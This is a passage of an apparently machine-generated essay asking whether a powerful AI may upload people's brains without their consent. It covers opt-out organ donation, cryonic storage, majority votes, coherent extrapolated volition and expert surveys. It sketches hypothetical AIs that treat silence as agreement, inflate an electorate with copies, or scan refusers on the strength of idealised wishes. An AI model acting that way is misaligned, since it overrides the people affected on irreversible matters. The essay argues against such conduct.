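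People may have become more favourable to uploading, as Thornton and colleagues conclude, but the samples were small, and the later participants had just spent over an hour on stories about two sympathetic characters. No control group answered without seeing the stories, so the researchers can't separate the stories' effect from a change in public opinion. With 128 participants, the true figure could also be several points above or below 38 per cent because of sampling error alone.

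If the 38 per cent figure held for people like Omar, it would be well above the 17 per cent threshold, but below the 50 per cent threshold for a man who would have been horrified. It is far below Chloe's 91 per cent, and the survey asked only about people whose bodies were dying, so the share of healthy people who want uploading now is probably lower. Many participants were also unsure, and the formula doesn't account for them. An unsure person does not yet want uploading, but may not mind it as much as Ben does, so treating her as a refuser could overstate the harm.

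Even people who said yes might not have wanted the upload the AI had in mind. Living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular form of existence in the study. Just over half preferred a physical body, although a robot body did not appeal to most people either. For lifespan, 41 per cent preferred a fixed extra term that they could choose, over a third preferred immortality, and just under a quarter wanted neither. Only 28 per cent would accept surviving as a copy. An AI that took Omar's silence as agreement and started him in the simulated town would also have had to choose his surroundings and his lifespan.

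### What organ donation shows about silence

Some governments already treat silence as agreement in organ donation. Under an opt-out rule, also called presumed or deemed consent, adults are potential donors unless they have objected, whereas under an opt-in rule only people who register are donors. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, argue that many people have no settled preference about donation and construct one when asked, so the form of the question affects their answer.

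"Do Defaults Save Lives?" (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) describes an online experiment in which 161 people were asked to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42 per cent chose to become one. When the default was to be a donor, 82 per cent remained one. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79 per cent chose to be donors. Participants could change their status with one mouse click, so laziness probably explains little of the gap. They may have taken the default as a recommendation, or felt that departing from it meant giving something up.

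The gap between real countries was even larger. In the four European opt-in countries the researchers compared, 4 to 28 per cent of people counted as consenting, while in the opt-out countries 86 to almost 100 per cent did. But in an opt-out country, everyone who has not objected counts as consenting, including people who have never thought about the question, so Austria's figure of 99.98 per cent does not mean that almost every Austrian wanted to be a donor. The researchers estimated that opt-out rules were associated with only about 16 per cent more actual donations, or 16.4 donors per million people instead of 14.1. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) reviewed experiments and comparisons across countries and over time. It found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under presumed consent, but describes presumed consent as one factor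 among many.

Wales adopted an opt-out rule for organ donation in December 2015. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation* reports that 61 per cent of 205 potential donor cases ended in consent over the next eighteen months, up from a low of 45.8 per cent in 2014/15. The figure was also about 61 per cent in the 46 cases where the person had left no decision and the law deemed them to have consented. The law may explain only part of the increase in Wales, because consent rates in the rest of the UK also rose, from 58.6 to 63.1 per cent.

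England followed in May 2020, and *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* reports that consent did not rise there. The pandemic began at about the same time, so the law's effect is hard to isolate. Across the UK, consent fell from 69 per cent in 2020/21 to 57 per cent in 2025/26, according to West Midlands News' *People in the Midlands asked to be 'One in a Million'*.

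An opt-out rule can coexist with falling consent because British doctors still consult the family, and many families do not accept silence as agreement. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that in one year, families did not support donation in 602 cases where the law presumed consent, which was 55 per cent of those approached. Families overruled a relative's registered or expressed wish to donate in another 167 cases. They agree about 90 per cent of the time when the person had registered, but less than half the time when they don't know what the person wanted.

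Some people object to the presumption itself. The title of one British interview study quotes a participant: *"If I donate my organs it's a gift, if you take them it's theft"*. Another, *It's like being conscripted, one volunteer is better than 10 pressed men*, examined the views of people who planned to opt out. A person may be willing to give something and still resent others assuming they may take it if she says nothing. Chloe might feel the same if she found that the AI had put her on the list for uploading.

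Organ donation by default is also much easier to justify than uploading by default. Around 90 per cent of the British public support donation in principle, but only about 40 per cent had registered when researchers cited that figure, so many of those who hadn't registered were probably willing. One donor can help several patients who would otherwise die, and the donor is legally dead when surgeons take the organs. Chloe is alive, there is no comparable evidence that she would want to be uploaded, and the scan would not save anybody else.

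### Would people accept digital copies by default?

A survey experiment in August 2023 tested a case closer to uploading. Researchers asked 222 American adults to imagine that Catherine, a woman in her twenties, had died in a car accident, and that her friends were thinking of paying a company to recreate her as a virtual android from her messages, recordings and pictures. Eleven per cent of participants thought this socially acceptable when nobody knew what Catherine had wanted, compared with 27 per cent when her parents had agreed.

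Half of the participants then learned that Catherine had said yes before she died, and the other half that she had said no. In the first group, 58 per cent found the copy acceptable, compared with 3 per cent in the second. The first group also rated the copy about two points more acceptable on the survey's five-point scale. Most participants therefore treated her silence as much closer to a refusal than to agreement, and her parents' approval only partly made up for it. When participants imagined themselves in Catherine's place, 28 per cent would have agreed to the copy and 59 per cent would not.

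The experiment supports an opt-in rule for such copies, and the published analysis explains why with a simple model. Suppose registering a choice takes some effort or causes some distress, *e*. Under an opt-in rule, only people who expect to gain more than *e* from being copied will register. Under an opt-out rule, only people who expect to lose more than *e* will object, so anyone who would lose less will be copied anyway. If most people dislike the idea, more of them will have to register under an opt-out rule, and some who would rather have been left alone will be copied.

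Catherine's copy would have been a simulation built from her data, not an emulation of her brain, and she was already dead. A destructive scan could do Chloe much more harm than an unwanted chatbot could do Catherine, but it might also let Chloe survive, which no chatbot could do for Catherine. People might therefore accept uploading a dying stranger without consent more readily than they accepted copying Catherine. The experiment did not test this. It used an online panel and excluded about a third of respondents for failing comprehension questions, so its percentages are rough guides to public opinion.

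### Is an opt-out rule fair to people who never hear of it?

Silence can amount to agreement. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) imagines a chairman telling a meeting that next week's session will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asking whether anyone objects. Nobody does, and by staying silent they consent. Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if people know they are being asked for it, have a reasonable and clearly defined time in which to object, can object easily, and would not suffer badly for objecting.

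An employee who slept through the chairman's question has not agreed to anything, and neither has someone who never heard that the AI would scan her unless she objected. The AI might have announced the rule on television, written to every household and waited a year, but she could have been in hospital, unable to read the letter, or so used to unwanted mail that she threw it away. Suppose 1,000 healthy people in a large city missed the announcement. Even if 38 per cent of them wanted uploading, which is a figure for dying people, the AI would scan 620 who did not want it or had not decided. Advertising the rule more widely would reduce the number who missed it, but those who still missed it would not have consented.

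English donation law partly addresses this problem. It does not presume consent from children, people who lacked the capacity to understand the rule for a significant period before their death, or people who had lived in England for less than a year. But many other adults don't know about the law. Registering as a donor is also easier than opting out. According to *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, about 89 per cent of people who register as donors do so when they apply for or renew a driving licence, while anyone who wants to opt out must use a website or an app. Someone without internet access who knows about the rule and objects to it could still have trouble recording a refusal.

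An unfair default may be tolerable when asking everyone would be too expensive and the harm from a mistake is small. Neither is true here. A powerful AI could talk to everyone in the town on the same afternoon, in their own language, and leave the letter as a reminder. If it chooses an opt-out rule instead, it is presumably relying on some people not to answer.

Even if an AI asked everyone about uploading, some people would not give a decision. When Virginia began requiring people to state a choice about organ donation, about 24 per cent of the first million said that they were undecided. The Netherlands writes to every adult resident, sends a reminder, and then registers those who still haven't replied as having no objection to donation. An AI that used the Dutch method for uploading could be sure that its letters had arrived, but not that the people who ignored them had agreed. Chloe might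 put the letter in a drawer because the subject frightens her, or she might tell the AI that she doesn't know, which is a perfectly good answer. In either case, the AI should leave her in her body and let her raise the subject again if she wants to.

### Could the AI store a brain and decide later?

The AI may have a less drastic option for Omar than running an upload. It could let doctors try to save him and, if they fail, preserve his brain after death. Cryonics companies already attempt this. Head describes how Alcor replaces a patient's blood with chemicals that let tissue cool to −120°C without forming ice, then stores the tissue in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Preserving Omar's brain might allow a later upload, which cremation would permanently rule out.

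Preservation needs much less support than uploading. Suppose that, because revival may never work, preservation gives a silent person half the value of being uploaded at once, so *B* is 5. If the people who would not have wanted it lose only an ordinary funeral, *H* might be 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5/5.5, or about 9 per cent. Preservation also fits the emergency exception better, since Lord Goff would let a doctor do only what can't wait, and the upload can wait.

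Preservation can do harm, though. Many Jews and Muslims consider prompt burial a religious duty, and if Omar was one of them, *H* could easily be 5 and the threshold 50 per cent. Preservation can also harm the living. After JS died, the hospital complained that her mother had been preoccupied with the arrangements on JS's last day, and that the volunteers were so disorganised that staff felt pressed to allow procedures nobody had agreed. Jackson made no finding on these complaints. An AI would presumably be better organised, but it might still need to cool Omar's head while his wife wanted to hold his hand. If she objects on his behalf, the AI should let her bury him, just as British doctors usually accept a family's refusal of organ donation.

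The AI should also keep the brain rather than scan it and store the recording. A destructive scan would leave uploading as the only way to bring Omar back. A preserved brain might allow other methods, including repairing his body, which more theories of survival would count as saving him. Someone could also copy a recording and run it in secret, as in the case of the thief and Ben, while a frozen brain is much harder to steal and can't be run without a scan. But no preservation method is completely neutral. Chemicals that fix the wiring in place, for example, may protect the information an upload needs while making the tissue harder to revive.

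Storage also doesn't let the AI ask Omar. It would have to revive him first, and if uploading is the only method available, it would have to upload him before it could ask his permission. His upload might approve, but that approval would come after the fact. During the delay, the AI can look for evidence it did not have on the night of the crash. His wife may remember a conversation, or a letter may turn up in which he said he would try anything to see his children grow up. Scientists may also learn more about whether uploads are conscious.

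Omar did not consent to anything by being frozen, and his silence is no better evidence of his wishes after thirty years than it was in the ambulance. But whoever keeps the brains may come to regard storage as partial agreement. An AI that has paid for liquid nitrogen for thirty years might think it wasteful not to upload the people it has stored. Before it preserves anyone, the AI should therefore commit to uploading a person only if there is positive evidence that they would have wanted it, and should let someone independent judge that evidence. It should also let Omar's family end the storage and hold a funeral.

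## Could a majority authorise uploading everyone?

An AI that can't get permission from each person might ask for the town's permission instead. Suppose the town's 1,000 adults vote on whether the AI should upload all of them. After an honest campaign, 700 vote yes and 300, including Ben, vote no, a margin that would be a landslide in most referendums.

### What does the vote add?

If the AI can scan people one at a time, it doesn't need a vote. It can upload the 700 and leave the 300 in their bodies, so all 1,000 get what they chose for themselves. The only thing the vote could add is permission to scan the 300.

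Majorities can reasonably settle many questions, but mostly ones that need a single answer for the whole group. Everyone in a town has to drive on the same side of the road, so if people disagree, some of them have to lose the vote. The 700 may need similar votes after they upload, perhaps about the laws of the simulated town. But the town doesn't need a single answer about uploading, just as it doesn't need one about whom to marry, because the AI can scan Ana without scanning Ben.

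Some of the 700 may also want other people uploaded, such as a brother, or refusers who they think are throwing their lives away. Ronald Dworkin called such wishes external preferences, because they are about what other people get. He argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* that counting them gives some people extra weight. If people who never swim vote for a swimming pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer in effect gets a second vote. If the AI counts what the 700 want for Ben, he has one vote in a thousand on what happens to his own brain.

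John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who join a political community agree to let the majority decide for it. He also held that nobody can give away a power he doesn't have. None of the 700 has the right to have Ben scanned against his will, so it is hard to see how they could jointly give the AI that right. A defender of the vote could reply that governments tax and imprison people, which private citizens may not do. But governments usually justify those powers by something besides the vote, such as the need to prevent crime or pay for roads.

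Voting in the referendum doesn't bind Ben either. The AI would have applied the result to him even if he hadn't voted, so voting no was his only way to protect himself. If he had signed an agreement beforehand to accept the result, the AI would have some evidence of consent, but he could still withdraw that consent before the scan.

People who lose an election can usually try to win the next one, but a vote to upload everyone would be irreversible once it passed. Until then, the town could keep voting. If it voted every year and each vote had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one yes in twenty years would be about 64 per cent. The AI could also change the electorate. If only 300 people voted yes, the AI could upload them and make two extra copies of each. The following year, 900 uploads could outvote the 700 people still in their bodies.

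People who favour uploading have their own reason to distrust this kind of authority. If 700 voters can have Ben uploaded against his will, 700 voters in the next town can forbid Ana to upload. Those who want to upload may be in the minority, since fewer than half of the participants in the small surveys done so far said they would do it.

### When choices get in each other's way

Letting each person choose separately is harder to defend when one person's decision affects another person's rescue. A shared deadline alone doesn't create this problem. If an asteroid will destroy the town in a week, the AI can scan the people who agree and help the others to leave or stay.

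But suppose the only working scanner destructively scans everyone within range in a single pulse. If the AI uses it, it scans the 300 too. If it doesn't, the 700 lose the rescue they want. The AI should first get the 300 out of range. If it can't, it could at least wait to scan until the last minute before impact, then erase the refusers' recordings without running them. The 300 would lose a minute of life, and nobody would wake up with Ben's memories.

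Some people would still object that it is wrong for the AI to kill people just because they are about to die. If the pulse is justifiable, it is because the 700 have so much to gain and the 300 have so little left to lose. It matters little that the 700 are a majority. If 300 people wanted to be rescued and 700 refused, the AI would still have a strong reason to use the pulse, because those 300 would still be about to die.

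Scarcity can also make refusal look impossible to allow. Suppose that the town has 1,000 units of power. An upload running at normal speed uses one unit, and a person in a body needs three for food, heat and medicine. Uploading the 700 and supporting the 300 would take 1,600 units, while uploading everyone would take 1,000. The 700 might argue that the town therefore has to upload everyone.

But uploads can run more slowly. If power use falls in proportion to speed, 700 uploads running at a seventh of normal speed need only 100 units, which leaves 900 for the 300 people in bodies. An upload's day would feel as long as before, although a week would pass outside. Ben can't slow his body down to need less food. Slowed uploads would fall behind events outside, though, and if the power was going to run out on a fixed date, they would experience less time before then. Even if fairness limited how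 much power Ben could take, it wouldn't follow that the AI could scan him. It could offer to upload him when his share ran out, and he could refuse.

Some refusers might block other people's rescue. Suppose a flood is coming and the AI can build its scanner only where Greta's house stands. She doesn't want to be uploaded and won't move. Perhaps the AI may carry her out and pay her for the house, as a government may force someone to sell land for a flood barrier. But once she is out, scanning her would not help anyone else.

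Other refusers might break into the data centre because they think the scanner kills people. They would be overriding Ana's informed choice on the basis of a disputed theory, just as the AI would be overriding Ben's if it scanned him. The AI may protect Ana with locks and guards, and detain people who attack the scanner. If three of the refusers are planning an attack, it may act against those three, but not against the other 297, who haven't threatened anyone.

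### Vaccination, taxes and conscription

A defender of universal uploading could point out that governments often force people to do things for the sake of others. In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents who had not been vaccinated recently to get vaccinated. A pastor named Henning Jacobson refused, saying that a vaccination had made him very ill as a child, and a court fined him $5. The US Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members.

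That argument depends on the fact that a man with smallpox can infect his neighbours, including those who can't safely be vaccinated. Ben can't infect Ana's upload by staying in his body. If he did endanger other people, the case would support stopping the danger, but only within limits. Harlan suggested that the courts could protect an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous. Massachusetts's highest court had already said that officials could not vaccinate anyone by force, and that the most a refuser faced was the $5 fine. The precedent therefore comes nowhere near justifying a procedure that destroys a healthy man's brain.

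The later use of the case shows the danger of stretching the idea of harm to others. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited *Jacobson* and wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. Buck had no disease that anyone could catch, but the state claimed that any children she had would be a burden on society. The 700 could complain about the expense of keeping a hospital open for refusers, but if expense counts as harm to others, a majority could do almost anything to people who are ill or old.

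Taxes rest on a different idea, that people who benefit from a shared project should help pay for it. Ben may owe money for the flood barrier that protects his house. But universal uploading gives him nothing he wants, and even if he owed something for it, he would owe money rather than his brain.

Conscription is the hardest precedent to dismiss, because it forces people to risk death for others. Its defenders argue that a country may not survive if it relies on volunteers. The 700 can't make this argument about Ben, since their uploads will work just as well without his. Many countries with conscription also let people who object to killing do other work instead, so they respect some deeply held refusals even in wartime.

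### What would it cost to leave people in their bodies?

The 700 might say that biological humans need farmland, hospitals and breathable air, and that these resources could support far more uploads. But Greenblatt estimates that a powerful AI would need less than a billionth of its eventual resources to keep humans physically alive. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Uploading all the refusers would therefore save less than a billionth of the total, equivalent to less than a two-hundredth of a cent from a $50,000 annual salary.

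These figures are guesses from notes that Greenblatt described as low-effort and very speculative. He was writing about misaligned AIs that could spread through space, so his estimate doesn't cover an AI that has only one town's generator. Even a very powerful AI could be short of resources in the first few months, because he expected most of its losses to come from the early delay to its expansion.

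A critic replied that a billionth of everything within reach might still be an entire galaxy. Greenblatt agreed that the absolute amount could be very large, but thought an AI that cared slightly about people might still use such a small fraction for them. A claim of necessity depends on the fraction. If the uploads had all the other galaxies, none of them would lack what they needed because Ben kept his body. One could still argue that the last galaxy should go to new uploads, who would vastly outnumber the refusers, but those uploads don't exist yet, so they didn't vote and don't need rescuing.

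So the 700 are more likely to face a real shortage in the first winter than over the first million years. If the AI claims there is a shortage, it should show the 300 its figures and explain why the uploads can't run more slowly until spring.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In a referendum, a yes from someone who barely cares counts as much as a no from someone who is terrified, and some people would vote differently if they knew more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a more sophisticated way for a superintelligent AI to find out what humanity wants. The AI would model each person and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together" with everybody else. It would then act where those idealised wishes agreed.

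His simplest example is about Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would apply the same idea to much harder questions, tracking three complications. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's idealised wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard the wish would be to explain to the person as they are now.

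Agreement counts for more when many people share it, feel strongly and have clear views. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He also thinks it should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", meaning that the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one specific future. A future in which every living human has been uploaded is very specific, so the AI would need more agreement to bring it about than to prevent it.

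Yudkowsky doesn't give a formula, but a simple one shows how his idea might apply to the town. Suppose the AI rates the strength of each person's idealised wish from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores on each side. It counts opposition double, so that a proposal is easier to block than to approve.

| Idealised wishes about uploading everyone | Support | Opposition, doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
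| 700 in favour at strength 2, 300 against at strength 9 | 1,400 | 5,400 | The AI leaves the refusers alone |
| 700 in favour at strength 9, 300 against at strength 9 | 6,300 | 5,400 | The AI uploads everyone |
| 900 in favour at strength 9, 100 against at strength 9 | 8,100 | 1,800 | The AI uploads everyone |

The refusers are safe in the first case because the 700 only mildly want them to come. In the second, the AI scans the 300 although they care just as much as the majority. Counting opposition triple would protect them by raising their score to 8,100. But it would not protect them in the third case, where the AI predicts that 200 of the 300 would change their minds on reflection. The other 100 would score only 2,700 even when tripled, so the AI would scan them too, although they would still refuse after ideal reflection.

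The result also depends on which wish the AI measures. Most of the 700 may want their own upload at strength 9 but Ben's only at strength 1. Only the second wish is a reason to upload Ben, and it scores 700 against 5,400. An AI that asked people how much they wanted "universal uploading" could easily confuse the two.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says the AI should leave alone matters on which people's idealised wishes disagree. It should stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would disagree about them. Uploading could fall into either group. An AI that was unsure whether people survive uploading might treat it like pizza toppings and let each person choose. An AI that was convinced that refusers die unnecessarily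 might say that they share everyone else's wish not to die, and scan them to fulfil it.

### Does Yudkowsky's proposal protect refusers?

Yudkowsky expects some features of any good future to horrify people today, such as the possibility that the AI might upload everyone "whether they like it or not". In the same essay, he decides that his rules about agreement might not belong in the first version of the AI after all, because they could make that version too hard to replace with something better.

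One questioner worried that a majority could override individual rights. When Yudkowsky asked whether a small minority's idea of a right should have power over other people, the questioner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Ben could say the same. Yudkowsky replied that building this answer into the AI would settle a moral question on humanity's behalf. A process that started with everyone's combined wishes could later hand decisions back to individuals, but he thought one that started with separate individual wishes could never change the rules for how people affect each other. He accepted that his design is wrong if libertarianism is correct, and guessed that humanity would eventually choose a system with a bill of rights.

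His worry about permanent steps is reasonable, but it counts heavily against scanning Ben. If the combined process uploads him and it later turns out that individuals should have decided, he can't get his choice back. Yudkowsky also thinks that a human trying to help Fred should stop once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He says that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, though it is hard to see why greater power would make Fred's answer less important.

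Yudkowsky also doesn't claim that his process would have moral authority. He says he would have no obligation to change his own opinions to fit the result. An AI that used the process to predict what people want might do a lot of good, but it couldn't claim that humanity's idealised wishes gave it a right to Ben's brain.

### How much agreement is enough?

In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic described a dilemma. If the AI requires nearly everyone to agree, a small minority who think death is good could stop everyone else from becoming immortal. If it requires less, 99 per cent could agree to kill the other 1 per cent for fun. The process can't set the required level of agreement either, because it needs one before it can start.

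In the town, a requirement of 99 per cent would let eleven refusers prevent the other 989 people from being uploaded. Lowering it to 70 per cent would let the 700 people in favour force uploading on the 300 who refuse. No percentage avoids both problems as long as the AI uploads either everyone or no one.

But in both halves of the dilemma, some people are deciding about other people's lives. The minority wants to keep Ana mortal, and the majority wants to get rid of its neighbours. If each adult decides about their own body, Ana can upload without anyone else's approval, and no majority, however large, can authorise uploading Ben without his consent.

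The dilemma remains for things that people have to share. Suppose the uploads want to cover the town's farmland with solar panels. One farmer can stop the project if every refuser has a veto, but the refusers may lose their food if a simple majority decides. A voting threshold alone won't settle this fairly, because the AI also has to consider what each side would lose. It might allow the panels only after providing the refusers with food from somewhere else.

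### A say over what others want for you

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals to give a powerful AI, thinks the problem comes from asking what a group wants. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025), he imagines that 51 per cent of humanity agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent. Some voting rules always choose an option that would beat each alternative in a head-to-head vote. An AI following such a rule would hurt the 49 per cent as much as it could, even though the majority barely cared. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter people with such a weak preference, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

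The same thing could happen in the town without malice. The 700 might slightly prefer universal uploading because it would be tidier to close the hospital. "Upload everyone" would then beat "let each person choose" by 700 votes to 300, even though the 700 would hardly notice the difference and Ben might lose his life.

One proposed remedy is for people's representatives to bargain as if the AI would pick one vote at random and let it decide everything. The 300 would have a 30 per cent chance of winning the draw, so the 700 would have a good reason to compromise with them. But *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that this rewards people for wanting to hurt others. A few fanatics who sincerely want the AI to torture all heretics could demand a lesser punishment for the heretics in return for giving up the torture.

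Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want everyone else to live in hell, and that the other 99 per cent value heaven at 1 and hell at −100. A random draw gives the 99 per cent a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of hell, which averages −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so they would give the 1 per cent almost anything to avoid the draw.

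Cederborg concludes that changing the voting rule won't solve the problem. An AI that adopts a group's wishes will adopt wishes about each member, and in a group of billions, no member has meaningful influence over the wishes adopted about them. In his example, a man likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it. Nobody has any view about autonomy, so an AI that does what the group wants will change him.

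He compares people in a group with cells in a body. Someone who wants to upload may be happy for every cell in their body to die. An AI that uploads that person helps the person but not the cells. In the same way, an AI could do exactly what humanity wants and still be terrible for particular humans.

A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could say that the knuckle example leaves out real people's concern for autonomy, which would protect the man. The group might well want the AI to let each person run his own life. That is plausible, and the 700 in the town might agree to it if the AI asked. But Ben would then be safe only as long as enough of his neighbours wanted him to be.

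Cederborg instead proposes giving each person meaningful influence over the wishes that refer to her. Under a rule suggested in the 2023 post, the AI would ignore a wish about Steve unless it showed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. This would exclude the fanatics' wishes. It would also exclude the wishes of neighbours who want Ben uploaded so that they can close the hospital, because closing it has nothing to do with his well-being and he would not approve.

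But the rule might not protect Ben from people who want to save him. If Ana's brother wants Ben uploaded because he thinks Ben will otherwise die, his wish counts despite Ben's objection because it comes from concern for Ben's well-being. If enough people shared that wish, the AI could scan Ben against his will. To protect people who refuse, the rule should drop its exception for well-being when the procedure is permanent and the person disputes the benefit. In those cases, it should rely only on the person's actual approval, not on idealised consent.

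The rule also needs a way to tell whom each wish is about. Ben's wish that Ana would stay in her body is about Ana, so the AI should ignore it unless she wants it to count. The uploads' wish to cover the fields with solar panels isn't explicitly about Ben, but he needs the food grown there. An AI could apply the rule to every wish that mentioned Ben and still starve him by following other wishes. Cederborg regards this kind of influence as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

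### Sen's paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that giving people a say over their own lives can conflict with preferences that everyone shares. Suppose that Ana and Ben are close friends and the scanner has only one use left. Ben thinks uploading kills the person, so he would like neither of them to upload. If one of them must, he would rather it was him, to save Ana's life. Ana thinks people survive uploading. She would most like Ben to upload, but she would rather do it herself than waste the scanner's last use.

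| Outcome | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ben uploads | 1st | 2nd |
| Only Ana uploads | 2nd | 3rd |
| Nobody uploads | 3rd | 1st |

If the choice is between Ben uploading and nobody uploading, the only difference is what happens to Ben, so he should decide, and he would choose that nobody uploads. For the same reason, Ana should decide between uploading alone and nobody uploading, and she would choose to upload. Letting each of them decide about their own brain therefore leads to Ana uploading alone. But both of them would prefer Ben to upload alone. Whichever outcome the AI picks, it must either overrule one of them about their own brain or reject an outcome they both prefer.

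Sen proved that this problem is general. No rule for ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, always follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over even one personal choice each. Majority rule doesn't solve the problem, because it gives nobody the final say over anything.

An AI could try to use the paradox to justify uploading Ben, arguing that he and Ana agree his uploading would be better than hers. But Ben prefers that outcome only because he thinks it would save Ana from being killed. He would still rather nobody uploaded, and he hasn't agreed to anything. In later work, Sen pointed out that people can have a preference about someone else's life without wanting it to decide the matter. Ana may want Ben to take the place and still think the decision is his.

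Ana and Ben might also reach the outcome they both prefer by making a deal. Ben could offer to go into the scanner if Ana promised to stay out of it. If he made the offer freely, the AI would have his consent, although Ana should understand that he believes he is giving up his life for her. Without such an offer, the AI should not upload him and should let Ana decide whether to use the place.

The 700 can't appeal to a unanimous preference of this kind. They may prefer universal uploading to letting each person choose, but the 300 don't.

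## Could expert agreement authorise uploading everyone?

Voting can show how many people want to be uploaded, but not whether they would survive it. An AI might therefore ask the people who have studied the question, just as we ask engineers rather than voters whether a bridge is safe. If the experts agreed that people survive uploading, the AI could tell Ben that he was mistaken, and that it wasn't relying only on its own opinion. But to justify scanning him, it would have to show both that the experts knew the answer and that their knowledge gave somebody the right to overrule him.

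### What philosophers say

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey went to 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Of the 1,017 who answered a question on whether mind uploading ("brain replaced by digital emulation") was survival or death, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, and the rest gave some other answer. Many of them had volunteered for extra questions, so they may have been unusually interested in such problems, but a random sixth of the respondents, who got the question as part of their compulsory set, answered in much the same way.

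An AI that deferred to philosophers would therefore have to leave Ben alone. It might even have to turn Ana away, because twice as many philosophers think the scan would kill her as think she would survive.

The survey also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, and the split was much closer than on uploading, with 40.1 per cent choosing death and 35.2 per cent survival. The traveller steps out with a living brain, so the question doesn't depend on whether a computer can be conscious. Doubt about that may explain some of the extra opposition to uploading. In the same survey, 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8 per cent rejected it. If scientists showed that uploads were conscious, some of the majority who chose death for uploading might change their minds, but the teletransporter answers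 suggest that the profession would still be divided.

Philosophers are experts on the arguments about survival. They know which theories are consistent and what each theory implies about awkward cases. They have no special knowledge of whether a scan would capture Ana's memories, and they can't tell Ben what to want. When asked whether they would choose immortality, 44.9 per cent of them said yes and 41.3 per cent said no.

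### What neuroscientists say

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of whom had published on the physical basis of memory, while the others had abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12.1 per cent for the first group and 7.3 per cent for the second. Of those who answered the question, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". If they are right, a scan that recorded the connections and their strengths might capture most of what Ana remembers.

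Their answers to other questions were less encouraging. Just 45.6 per cent thought it possible in principle to read even one specific memory from a complete snapshot of a brain, molecules included, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that someone could in theory use a well-preserved animal brain to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. That rose to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the activity of the animal's brain cells while it was alive. (An AI that meant to upload Ana would do well to record her brain for a while first.)

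Some experts who appear to agree may mean different things by "memory". According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, molecular neuroscientists think of a stored memory as a concrete thing, such as a set of strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists think of it as information that circuits represent in their computations. Experts may also overestimate how many colleagues agree with them, so a neuroscientist who tells the AI that her field agrees may mostly be reporting her own view. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that a preserved brain would retain at least some readable memories, and what they thought other respondents would say. Respondents' own estimates clustered around roughly 10 and 75 per cent, but they correlated strongly (0.76) with what respondents thought others would say.

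The researchers asked respondents to set philosophical questions aside, so none of these answers is about whether a person would survive uploading. A neuroscientist could be certain that a perfect emulation was possible and still agree with Ben that it would be somebody else.

### What people who preserve brains say

In a 2025 survey, McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners what they thought of emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was carried out optimally. Of 22 respondents, 16 (73 per cent) at least leaned towards expecting revival with continuity of experience, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23 per cent) at least leaned against, and one was unsure.

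This is the most favourable result of the three surveys, and the least useful to the AI. The researchers invited only 46 people, mainly through their own networks and a conference on preservation. They told anyone who would never want preservation to answer as a particular customer might, so a few answers may be guesses about another person's opinion. Several of the researchers work for companies or charities that preserve people, and they warn that practitioners are likely to be optimistic about their own field. The practitioners are experts in keeping tissue intact, such as by cooling a brain without forming ice, but this doesn't tell anyone whether Ben would be alive after a scan.

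People who think uploading is survival also have more reason to enter the field than people who think it is death. Among philosophers who chose one of these views, about one chose survival for every two who chose death. If those who chose survival were five times as likely to take up brain preservation, they would outnumber the others in the field by five to two, making up 71 per cent of the total. Selection alone could therefore produce a figure close to the practitioners' 73 per cent, even if practitioners had learned nothing about survival from years of work in the field.

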